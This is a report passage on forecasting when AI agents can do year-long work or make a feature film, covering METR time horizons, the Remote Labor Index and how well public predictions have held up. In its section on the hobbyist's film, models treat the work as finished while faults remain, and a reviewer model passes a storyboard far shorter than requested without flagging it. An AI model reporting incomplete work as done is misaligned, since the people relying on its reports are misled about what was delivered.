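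Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never played a saxophone. However good the instructions become, nobody learns to play. He thinks written notes work tolerably well in programming, where most of what matters is already text, but would be brittle elsewhere.

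AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that teaching these skills beforehand would make little sense if models were close to learning on the job as people do. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

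The counterargument is that longer contexts, better notes and frequent new models will be enough without a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* argues that a model could learn on the job by keeping its working history in context, and notes that context lengths had been growing 30-fold a year. Patel's own experience lends this some support. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs but became good once he had shown it his corrections. The model lost what it had learned only because the session ended. Amodei was also more optimistic than Patel, and they spent about a quarter of an hour of their February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview discussing whether continual learning is necessary.

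Longer contexts have so far been the weakest part of the reply. Leading models' context windows still held about a million tokens in August 2026, no more than when Epoch AI made the argument. Most of the models Epoch AI tested on the board game also used the extra context poorly.

The case for keeping better records is stronger. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffold, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps and summarised long conversations. The second run was also cheaper, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. So a model can look much worse at learning than it is because its scaffold discards what it has worked out. But these puzzles are far shorter than a job that lasts months, and the result doesn't show that notes would work as well over a year.

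New models have brought large gains in general skill. According to Epoch AI, leading models in October 2026 won over 90% of games of the card game Slay the Spire at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, though a few months earlier they could barely win. A company that changes models twice a year gets such improvements without any learning on the job, but the new model doesn't know the company's customers, its kitchen or its director's taste. Notes can pass on some of this knowledge, but Fable 5.1 couldn't match Epoch AI's graphic style even when given examples.

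Patel's diagnosis was accurate for the models of 2025, and it still describes much of what goes wrong with Luna. He was probably too pessimistic about notes, since models went from learning nothing in the board game to learning something in about three months. But they gained only five extra objectives in a game with fixed rules, which is far less than an editor learns in the first six months of a job. Patel may also have become more optimistic. StationLM lists an August 2026 episode of his podcast called *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, whose topics include how to align models that keep updating.

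### Which stages need it most

An agent can keep a written record of a whole film in one current context window. If it spends 300 tokens describing each of the 1,350 shots in a 90-minute film, the descriptions take 405,000 tokens. A 40-token comment from the director on each of 6,750 takes adds 270,000, for a total of 675,000. The agent can then check details such as a coat or a beard against the record.

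Editing and revision are the harder stages. When the director says that a pause in the third scene should last longer, a good human editor starts leaving longer pauses elsewhere, and learns from a few more comments which kinds of scene she meant. An agent with all 6,750 comments in view may still apply each one only to the shot it was about. Until agents get better at generalizing from comments, a director will have to keep correcting the same kind of mistake, which makes supervised work much slower than it first appears.

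Ordering and bookkeeping mostly need an accurate database. Choosing products, judging suppliers and managing staff depend more on experience, and a small shop provides very little of it. If each new product takes a month to test and the shop tests three at a time, the agent gets 36 results in a year. The model that Tong and colleagues trained to predict citations learned from more than 700,000 comparisons. A human shopkeeper gets the same 36 results, but she can also talk to the customers who didn't buy.

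Building a virtual world needs the least long-term memory of the three, because the project files record nearly everything and the agent can run the game to see what it does. The agent needs more memory once the world opens to players. Suppose it slows down the fast ferry in January because that ferry wins too often, and in March the players discover that the large ferry can block the harbour entrance. If the agent has forgotten why it made the January change, it might speed the fast ferry up again to help against the blockade. The fast ferry would then win too often again as soon as players found a way round the blockade. A note would preserve the reason for the change, but anticipating what these players will try next takes a kind of practice that agents have only just begun to benefit from.

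## Extrapolating from trends, and where this fails

Agents are improving quickly on almost every measure, but their past scores are limited evidence of when they will be able to make a whole film or run a whole company. The best-known trend tracks the length of the software tasks that agents can complete. If it continues, some time in 2028 agents will have an even chance of finishing a task that takes a person a full working year. However, this trend mostly covers work that a program can check. A cruder extrapolation from the Remote Labor Index (RLI) has agents completing half of its freelance projects in early 2027, but it is based on very few results.

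### How METR measures a time horizon

Agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR therefore measures an agent by its 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the agent completes on half of its attempts.

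METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. About four people typically attempt each task, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead. An agent attempts each task six times.

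METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the task's length. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, meaning it succeeds on about half of tasks of that length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours, which is 16 halved twice. The success curve is symmetrical around the 50% point, so the model should succeed about 20% of the time at 64 hours, which is 16 doubled twice.

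A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and someone who knows the project would often need much less time.

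### The estimates so far

The table's figures for o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information. The other figures come from METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
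| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 600-fold in three and a half years, doubling about every four and a half months. The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR calculated in early 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Faisal puts the latest doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which means the horizon grows tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post from early 2026, reported the same rate and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable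 share of spending on computing power. By November 2026 no slowdown had appeared.

The estimates for the strongest models are the least certain. Of the 228 tasks METR used until May 2026, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Human testers ran out of time after eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, so METR estimated most of the longer times. When a model solves nearly all the long tasks, METR also has little evidence of the model's limit. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours on these tasks is unreliable.

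In November 2026 METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should make the estimates for new models more reliable, although the human completion times for many of these tasks are also estimates.

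### When an agent could do a year's work

A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, which is 125 times as long as a 16-hour task, or about seven doublings. At 131 days each, seven doublings take two and a half years, so a model released in autumn 2028 would have an even chance of completing a 2,000-hour task. Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, reaching 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months each, that is about 20 months, which puts the date in spring 2028.

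An error in today's horizon changes these dates little. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, found that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. An error that large is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the dates by about five months. The doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in the reanalysis.

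The choice of period matters much more. The horizon would reach the 2,000-hour job 1.7 years after Mythos Preview if it doubles every 89 days, but 3.7 years after if it doubles every 196 days, as it did on average from 2019.

Some doublings of task length may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, but we cannot tell from their data whether that continues up to 2,000 hours.

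The calculation is harder to apply to a film, because adding up everyone's hours doesn't give the length of the task. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share them. Much of the work on a feature film can also be shared. Agents can generate many of its 1,350 shots in parallel, but they can't divide up the decisions that hold the story together in the same way. Nobody has established whether a feature is a 200-hour task in METR's sense or a 20,000-hour one. At 131 days per doubling, agents would take almost two and a half years to get from the first length to the second.

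### What a 50% success rate hides

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50% success threshold does not address reliability, which he considers the main problem with generative AI. A shop owner, for example, would be unlikely to leave the shop to an agent that has an even chance of failing.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert a 50% horizon into other success rates. If an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, its chance of success halves every *h* hours, where *h* is its 50% horizon. Its chance of completing a task that takes *t* hours is therefore 2^(−*t*/*h*), and the longest task it can complete with probability *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*) hours.

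The table applies this to a 16-hour horizon. The last column shows how long it would take to reach the same success rate on a 2,000-hour job if the horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Required success rate | Longest task now | Wait for a 2,000-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 2.5 years |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 years |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 3.5 years |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 4.7 years |

Requiring high reliability makes the longest task an agent can do today about seventy times shorter, but it delays when agents can do a 2,000-hour job by only about two years, provided that task length keeps doubling as it has.

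The model's prediction of 5.2 hours at 80% is close to the 4 hours that Naam gives for Mythos Preview. Its 99% prediction is much harder to check. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Agents' failures also aren't random, although Ord's model assumes they are. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent like this would be more reliable than the model suggests in a job made up only of tasks it always completes, but it would fail any job that requires a task it always fails.

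### Research tasks inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete their staff's tasks. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal time horizon. If the two groups of tasks take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on average, a logistic curve through both points gives the following results.

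| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But it is about an eighteenth as long as the work-week horizon that METR's tests give for GPT-6 Astra. Much of that gap may come from differences in how long the tasks take the people used for comparison. OpenAI's researchers know their projects, and Naam cites estimates that an expert can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. A task that takes a newcomer 40 hours could take an OpenAI researcher four.

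The 80% horizon hardly grew, which is more worrying for anyone who expects the trend to continue. It is less certain than the 50% horizon, since 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks used in the calculation. But Naam also arrives at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and at nine minutes for Google. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, as they have on its own tasks. If Naam is right, that doesn't hold for real research work.

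The tasks researchers chose to delegate also changed over time, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may account for some of the improvement. Success also varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

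### Why the method doesn't fit freelance work

Time horizons make sense only if longer tasks are harder. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the RLI by grouping projects by how long each had taken a human professional. The agents' success rate did not fall as the projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly.

In METR's formula, this means β is close to zero or even negative. An agent that completes 15.8% of projects at every length has no length at which it succeeds half the time, so its time horizon is undefined.

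The Center for AI Safety gives examples of why the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but agents still can't. Agents can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The result may be less general than it looks. The best agent completed only 38 projects, so each group contains few successes. Different kinds of work also take different amounts of time, so longer projects could be harder within a field such as animation even if no such pattern appears across all 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety accepts that length predicts success in some fields, such as coding, and says the overall pattern may change as models improve.

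Even so, the calculation for a 2,000-hour job doesn't automatically apply to a film or a business, because both combine many kinds of work. Making the Skyline advertisement shorter would not necessarily have made its animation acceptable.

### Extending the automation rate

A forecaster can avoid the problem of task length by extrapolating the RLI's automation rate directly. A rate of 2.5% means odds of 1 to 39, and 15.8% means odds of about 1 to 5.3, so the odds grew about sevenfold in the roughly eight months between the first results and those of July 2026. At that pace they would reach 1 to 1, a rate of 50%, after another 6.7 months, in early 2027.

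Assuming that the odds grow steadily is the same as fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds). An advantage is that the predicted rate can never exceed 100%. But with only a start and an end point, other curves fit equally well.

| What stays constant | Automation rate reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| The percentage growth of the rate | December 2026 |
| The growth of the odds | Early 2027 |
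| The number of percentage points gained per month | Spring 2028 |

The intermediate results don't show which curve is right. The record had risen to only 2.9% with a newer version of Manus and 4.2% with Opus 4.6 before it jumped in July, when the agents also had a better setup. That jump accounts for nearly three quarters of the total rise in log-odds. If half of the total rise was a one-time gain from the new setup, the projected date for reaching 50% moves to about August 2027.

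That assumption may be too pessimistic, because scaffolds and budgets had been improving before July and could improve again.

The log-odds line reaches 35% in mid-November 2026, so newer scores offer a simple check. Mowshowitz describes Fable 5.2's result as a large gain, which fits the line's prediction that scores are rising but doesn't show how fast they are rising. A score of only 20% in mid-November would imply that agents won't reach 50% until summer 2028.

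An automation rate of 50% on the RLI would not mean that agents were halfway to making a film. Agents complete the easiest projects first, so the remaining half may take longer to automate, and the RLI leaves out some of the work that a film requires.

### Whether progress in one field carries over to others

The best argument for extending the trend to creative and managerial work is that the same models do those jobs too. An improvement in how Claude plans or checks its work could help it budget a film as well as write a program. METR found similar exponential trends in time horizons across several fields, although the horizons themselves differed widely. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

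If agents' horizons grow at the same rate in every field, even a very large gap between two fields only means that one trails the other by a fixed time. For example, if agents' horizon in a field is a thousandth of their horizon in software, that field is about ten doublings behind, or about 3.6 years if each doubling takes 131 days.

Falling costs help too. If the price of a run drops tenfold, the same budget covers ten times as many takes of a shot, or a critic at every stage. Leading models already differ this much in price, for example on Agents' Last Exam.

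People who doubt that trends will continue also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over the previous 18 months was faster than most forecasters had expected. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, said that by March her January forecast for software looked much too conservative.

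AI capabilities may grow at different rates in different fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's November results also support this. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are more like choosing a story or a product than debugging is. But this single round of results shows only that agents are behind on such work, and later rounds are needed to show whether they are catching up.

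Even in software, METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of differences: a program marks every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. A shopkeeper regularly deals with all the conditions that these tasks lack or rarely include. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

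AI agents look less impressive on long work by another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best expenditure horizon was $3,300, about the price of 22 hours of an engineer's time at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. The contest had already cut training time from 45 minutes to under two, so the easy improvements were gone. The measure also requires a result that can be counted, such as seconds saved, so it can't be used for creative work such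 as improving a film.

Differences in growth rates matter most when a job needs every stage to succeed, because agents can't do the whole job until they can do the slowest stage. Suppose the ferry film requires 40 hours of planning, which agents can already do, and 16 hours of editing, where their horizon is only 15 minutes. Their editing horizon must double six times to reach 16 hours. If it grows as fast as their software horizon, that will take 22 months. If it doubles only once a year, it will take six years, and further progress in planning won't shorten the wait. These numbers are invented, and nobody has yet measured the real ones for editing, negotiation or managing staff.

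An ability can also exist for years before many people use it. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize production around it. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, similarly argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control.

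Slow adoption is a weaker objection for films than for businesses. Two brothers could make *Dreams of Violets* without waiting for the rest of the industry to change, but an agent that runs a shop depends on banks, suppliers and other retailers, and some of them block agents altogether.

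## Forecasts already made and how they have fared

Besides extrapolating agents' test scores, people have predicted when AI would be able to do whole jobs, such as making a film from a prompt or running a company. The predicted dates have mostly been too early, while those for narrower skills, such as writing a school essay, have more often been too late. Some of the most famous predictions can't be scored because nobody specified what would count as fulfilling them.

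### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast starts with its original wording, because headlines tend to drop the conditions. The next steps are to work out how much human help the wording allows and what standard of quality it sets, and then to find the strongest evidence from before the deadline. The verdict is met, missed, still open, or too vague to decide. If the wording has two sensible readings, each gets a verdict, and the ambiguity doesn't matter if both verdicts are the same.

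In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman expected an AI to pass his business test within two years, according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023). To pass, the AI has to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" with $100,000, according to the instruction quoted in Analytics India Magazine. It should need only minimal human intervention, according to a fuller Bloomberg description quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again*.

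Suleyman's forecast was wrong whether the million meant revenue or profit, which the wording leaves unclear. In spring 2025, shortly before the deadline, Claude lost money running a shop in Anthropic's office, with people carrying the stock. The forecast would still have been wrong with a deadline of December 2026, by which time three leading models had lost money on all 15 businesses in Make Me a Million-Bench.

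A more serious gap, which a commenter on Language Log spotted, is that the test sets no limit on failed products. An AI with only a 2% chance of a tenfold return on each try would probably succeed at least once in 100 tries, and its developers could present a success as a pass.

When a forecaster gives a probability, the Brier score measures how far off it was:

score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Exame's *Startups de uma pessoa só* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave a 70–80% chance that 2026 would bring a billion-dollar company with a single employee. At 75%, he scores 0.06 if it happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. A forecast of 10% would score 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, and a forecast of 50% would score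 0.25 either way. A single score is weak evidence of skill, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

### A film from a prompt

Thousands of traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability, have bet on a question by the writer Scott Alexander: *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*. His example is a 120-minute crossover between Star Trek and Star Wars. The film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". The AI needn't be public, as long as someone confirms that it exists.

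The odds fell from 38% in May 2025 to 26% in April 2026, even though video models improved during that time. Presumably, traders thought the models weren't improving fast enough to meet the deadline.

Making a film "to a prompt" implies unassisted work, but the question leaves open who decides whether the film is good enough and whether the best of a hundred attempts may count. FutureSearch has rewritten the question with a minimum length of 90 minutes, a deadline of 1 January 2028, and quality criteria that include a coherent story, consistent characters and good sound. A judge would still have to decide what is comparable to a studio film.

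The odds depend heavily on how good the film has to be. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality movie* requires only the level of *The Room*, a famously bad drama, with a minimally coherent plot and a film that isn't too painful to sit through. In September 2024 traders gave that a 68% chance. The two markets' prices come from different dates, but the lower standard probably explains most of the gap.

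The closest attempt at a feature is a 108-minute adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*, made in 2026. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, written by the hobbyist who made the film, describes how Claude Fable 5 coordinated eleven other models. Fable ran hours of video generation, repaired the pipeline and edited the storyboard without oversight, but the hobbyist calls the film a failure.

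Timing was one of the main problems. Fable's first storyboard ran only 49 minutes, although the instructions asked for a feature, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed it without flagging the length. Only 849 of the 6,358 clips, about 13%, made the final cut, a lower share than the one in five assumed earlier for a 90-minute film. At ten cents a second, all the footage would cost $5,146. After watching a cut, the maker typically wrote around 400 lines of comments. The models fixed the most common kinds of fault and then treated the work as finished, so some errors were still there at the third or fifth viewing.

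The film needed so much correction that it counts as supervised work, and it might not satisfy even the low-quality market. One reader found almost no continuity between cuts and often couldn't tell why things were happening. The maker expects these problems to be solved by the end of 2027, just before Alexander's deadline. Even if the maker is right, a film without these faults could fall well short of a big-budget one, so 26% looks a little high.

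### Elon Musk's films and games

In July 2025, Musk said that the first "watchable" 30-minute AI television show could appear by the end of that year, according to Kanchwala (2025), in *First Really Good AI Video Game Can Be Expected Next Year*. In October, he said that Grok would make "a movie that is at least watchable" by the end of 2026 and really good ones in 2027, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Elon Musk says his xAI company will release a ‘great AI-generated game’*.

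Musk's two promises about AI feature films are too vague to judge. He never said which viewers had to find the films tolerable, and in 2025 some people sat through such films while others couldn't bear them. He also never said whether a human director could help.

His July 2026 promise is easier to score because it specifies the length. He said Grok Imagine would make a "full-length movie of The Odyssey," faithful to Homer and to history, by the end of the year (CNN, *Elon Musk says his Grok Imagine AI platform will make ‘historically accurate’ Odyssey adaptation*, 2026). So far only the seven-minute first episode has come out, and its human director assembled it from clips of up to 15 seconds (Loupia, *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*, 2026).

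The forecast will very probably prove wrong. A 90-minute film would need about twelve more seven-minute episodes, and in early December less than four weeks remained. Historical accuracy may also be a problem. Sengupta reports in *Elon Musk’s AI Grok unveils first 'Odyssey' chapter* that many viewers thought they could spot inaccuracies.

Musk also said in October 2025 that xAI's game studio would "release a great AI-generated game before the end of next year". The following August, Grok 4.6 built a 3D shooter in 48 hours without human help, according to Тітаренко's *Grok 4.6 написав 3D-шутер за 48 годин без допомоги людини*. Allan (2026) reports in *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)* that Grok 4.7 made a game in the style of Grand Theft Auto from one prompt in September. By then, Musk was promising photorealistic games after the next coding model.

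These are demonstrations of a model, not releases by a studio, so the promise appears likely to fail simply because the studio won't have released a game. If it does release one in December, the outcome will depend on whether the game counts as "great". In January 2026 Musk promised high-quality games "at scale" for 2027. TweakTown's *Elon Musk says xAI will generate high-quality video games 'at scale'* took this to mean something closer to the blockbuster God of War than to a Tetris clone, but Musk's wording allows either. He could have made the standard clear by naming a minimum average review score.

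### The one-person billion-dollar company

In early 2024, Sam Altman predicted "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations pretty soon", as quoted in Armstrong's *The One Person Billion Dollar Company*. He added that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year a one-person company would first reach that value. According to Fortune (2024), he meant a founder who reaches the valuation without hiring anyone.

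Altman gave no date, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong, although it could still come true. It also allows for a lot of human work, because the founder can make every decision. The evidence therefore concerns people working with AI assistance and shows little about whether an agent could run a company.

People have put forward several firms as examples. In the table, Medvi's figures come from a New York Times report that The Star reprinted as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion company* (2026). Ben Broca's come from an August 2026 article on Sina Finance, and the rest come from Exame.

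| Company | People | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Medvi, weight-loss drugs | Founder, one employee, two contract engineers and several outside firms | $401 million in sales in 2025, heading for $1.8 billion in 2026 |
| Ben Broca's company, AI tools for founders | Founder only | About $10 million in revenue expected in 2026 |
| Base44, app building | Founder built it alone | Sold for $80 million |
| Midjourney, AI images | About 107 | $500 million in annual recurring revenue |
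| Cursor, AI code editor | 50 to 300, depending on the estimate | More than $2 billion in annualized revenue |

Medvi comes closest, and Altman told the New York Times that he appeared to have won his bet. Matthew Gallagher started the company with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools, which wrote the code, made the advertisements and answered customers. Medvi has no official valuation, and the $1.8 billion is its projected sales for a year. To be worth $1 billion, it would have to sell for about 15 times its 2025 profit of $65 million, which is plausible for a company growing this fast.

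The bigger problem is that the count of people leaves out those who work for outside firms. Two other companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, supply the doctors and handle the pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. Gallagher also replaced an online legal service and AI accounting tools with a law firm and an accounting firm, and hired agencies to buy advertising. His chatbot passed more than 1,000 calls to his phone when it couldn't satisfy customers. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* also finds the story less promising on closer inspection.

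Medvi misses Altman's one-person standard by one employee, Gallagher's brother, and by many more people if everyone who does the company's work counts. It would probably meet the ten-person version once an investor valued it at a billion dollars. Amodei's forecast will probably not come true by its date, since Broca's company has about $10 million in revenue, 1% of a billion.

Medvi also helps explain why Suleyman's forecast failed. Gallagher turned far less than $100,000 into far more than $1 million, so a person with AI tools could meet the financial target. Agents fell short because they had to find the opportunity and the partners themselves.

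In January 2024, Suleyman made a looser forecast that AI would be able to create and run its own business within five years, according to *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*. Agents have already created businesses and run them for three days at a loss. If that counts, the forecast came true early, but nobody will know until closer to 2029 whether AI can meet a stricter standard, such as running a business at a profit for a year.

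### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will reach various milestones. The median forecasts of the 352 who answered in 2016, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, were that AI would be able to write a high-school essay by 2026 and a bestselling book by 2049. Chatbots were writing good school essays by 2023, so the essay forecast was about three years too late.

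The bestseller question was about a story "good enough" to make the New York Times list. A book could meet that standard and sell no copies, or reach the list because its AI author was a novelty. A related question, about a song good enough for the US Top 40, has the same weakness.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment processing site from scratch by 2028. Agents have probably done this already, since both real-money trials had them build shops that could take payments through Stripe. Building a competitor to Stripe would be much harder and involve banks and regulators as well as code.

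The same survey gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could create a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new work. This too has probably happened. In a November 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos, 97% of 9,000 people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human music, although they weren't comparing it with a particular artist's work.

The wording of these surveys can matter more than the year they are done. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 69 years later, in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers should have been close together.

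### A bet and a scenario

At the end of 2024 Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had worked on AI policy at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

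Three of the ten tasks are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, each with little or no human involvement. Even if AI manages the other seven, Brundage needs one of these three, so the result may depend on what the judges think "calibre" means. The judges can't rely on an Oscar nomination, because the Academy now excludes AI-written scripts. An AI has already disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, but it is unclear whether that counts as a Nobel-calibre discovery, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics.

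*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, included forecasts specific enough to check. They expected mid-2025 agents to order food and add up spreadsheets but to struggle to attract users, which was about right. They also expected those agents to score 65% on the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 66% on a corrected version of the test that November, about five months late. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its forecasts for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

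The scenario described an early 2026 agent that was excellent at well-specified coding but bad at simple long tasks, such as beating an unfamiliar video game. It called this agent a "scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". That description would have fitted Luna at Andon Market quite well, and it fits the models that learned nothing from 30 board games in July, though it seems to fit later models less well. The scenario also predicted that people who could manage teams of AIs would earn a great deal in late 2026. One founder, Gallagher, has done so, but a single case doesn't establish a trend.

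### The verdicts together

| Forecast | Deadline | Human help allowed | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: $100,000 into $1 million | Mid-2025 | Minimal | Missed |
| Suleyman: AI creates and runs a business | January 2029 | Unclear | Too vague |
| Altman: one-person billion-dollar company | None | Founder in charge | Open |
| Amodei: the same | End of 2026 | Founder in charge | Open, probably a miss |
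| Alexander's question: studio-quality film | Early 2028 | None after the prompt | Open, 26% in April |
| Musk: watchable 30-minute show | End of 2025 | Unclear | Too vague |
| Musk: watchable film | End of 2026 | Unclear | Too vague |
| Musk: great game from xAI's studio | End of 2026 | Unclear | Open, probably a miss |
| Musk: full-length *Odyssey* | End of 2026 | Unclear | Open, very probably a miss |
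| 2016 survey: high-school essay | 2026 | None | Met about three years early |
| 2016 survey: bestselling book | 2049 | None | Open |
| 2023 survey: payment site | 2028 | None | Probably met early |
| 2023 survey: convincing song | 2028 | None | Probably met early |
| Brundage: eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Little or none on the hardest | Open |
| *AI 2027*: 65% on OSWorld | Mid-2025 | None | Missed by about five months |
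| Epoch AI researcher: even odds on day-long software tasks | End of 2026 | None | Met early |

The last row is a February 2026 forecast by an Epoch AI researcher, who asked when agents could do his own work. He expected that by December agents would have an even chance of completing software tasks about a day long. By September, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon was about a work week.

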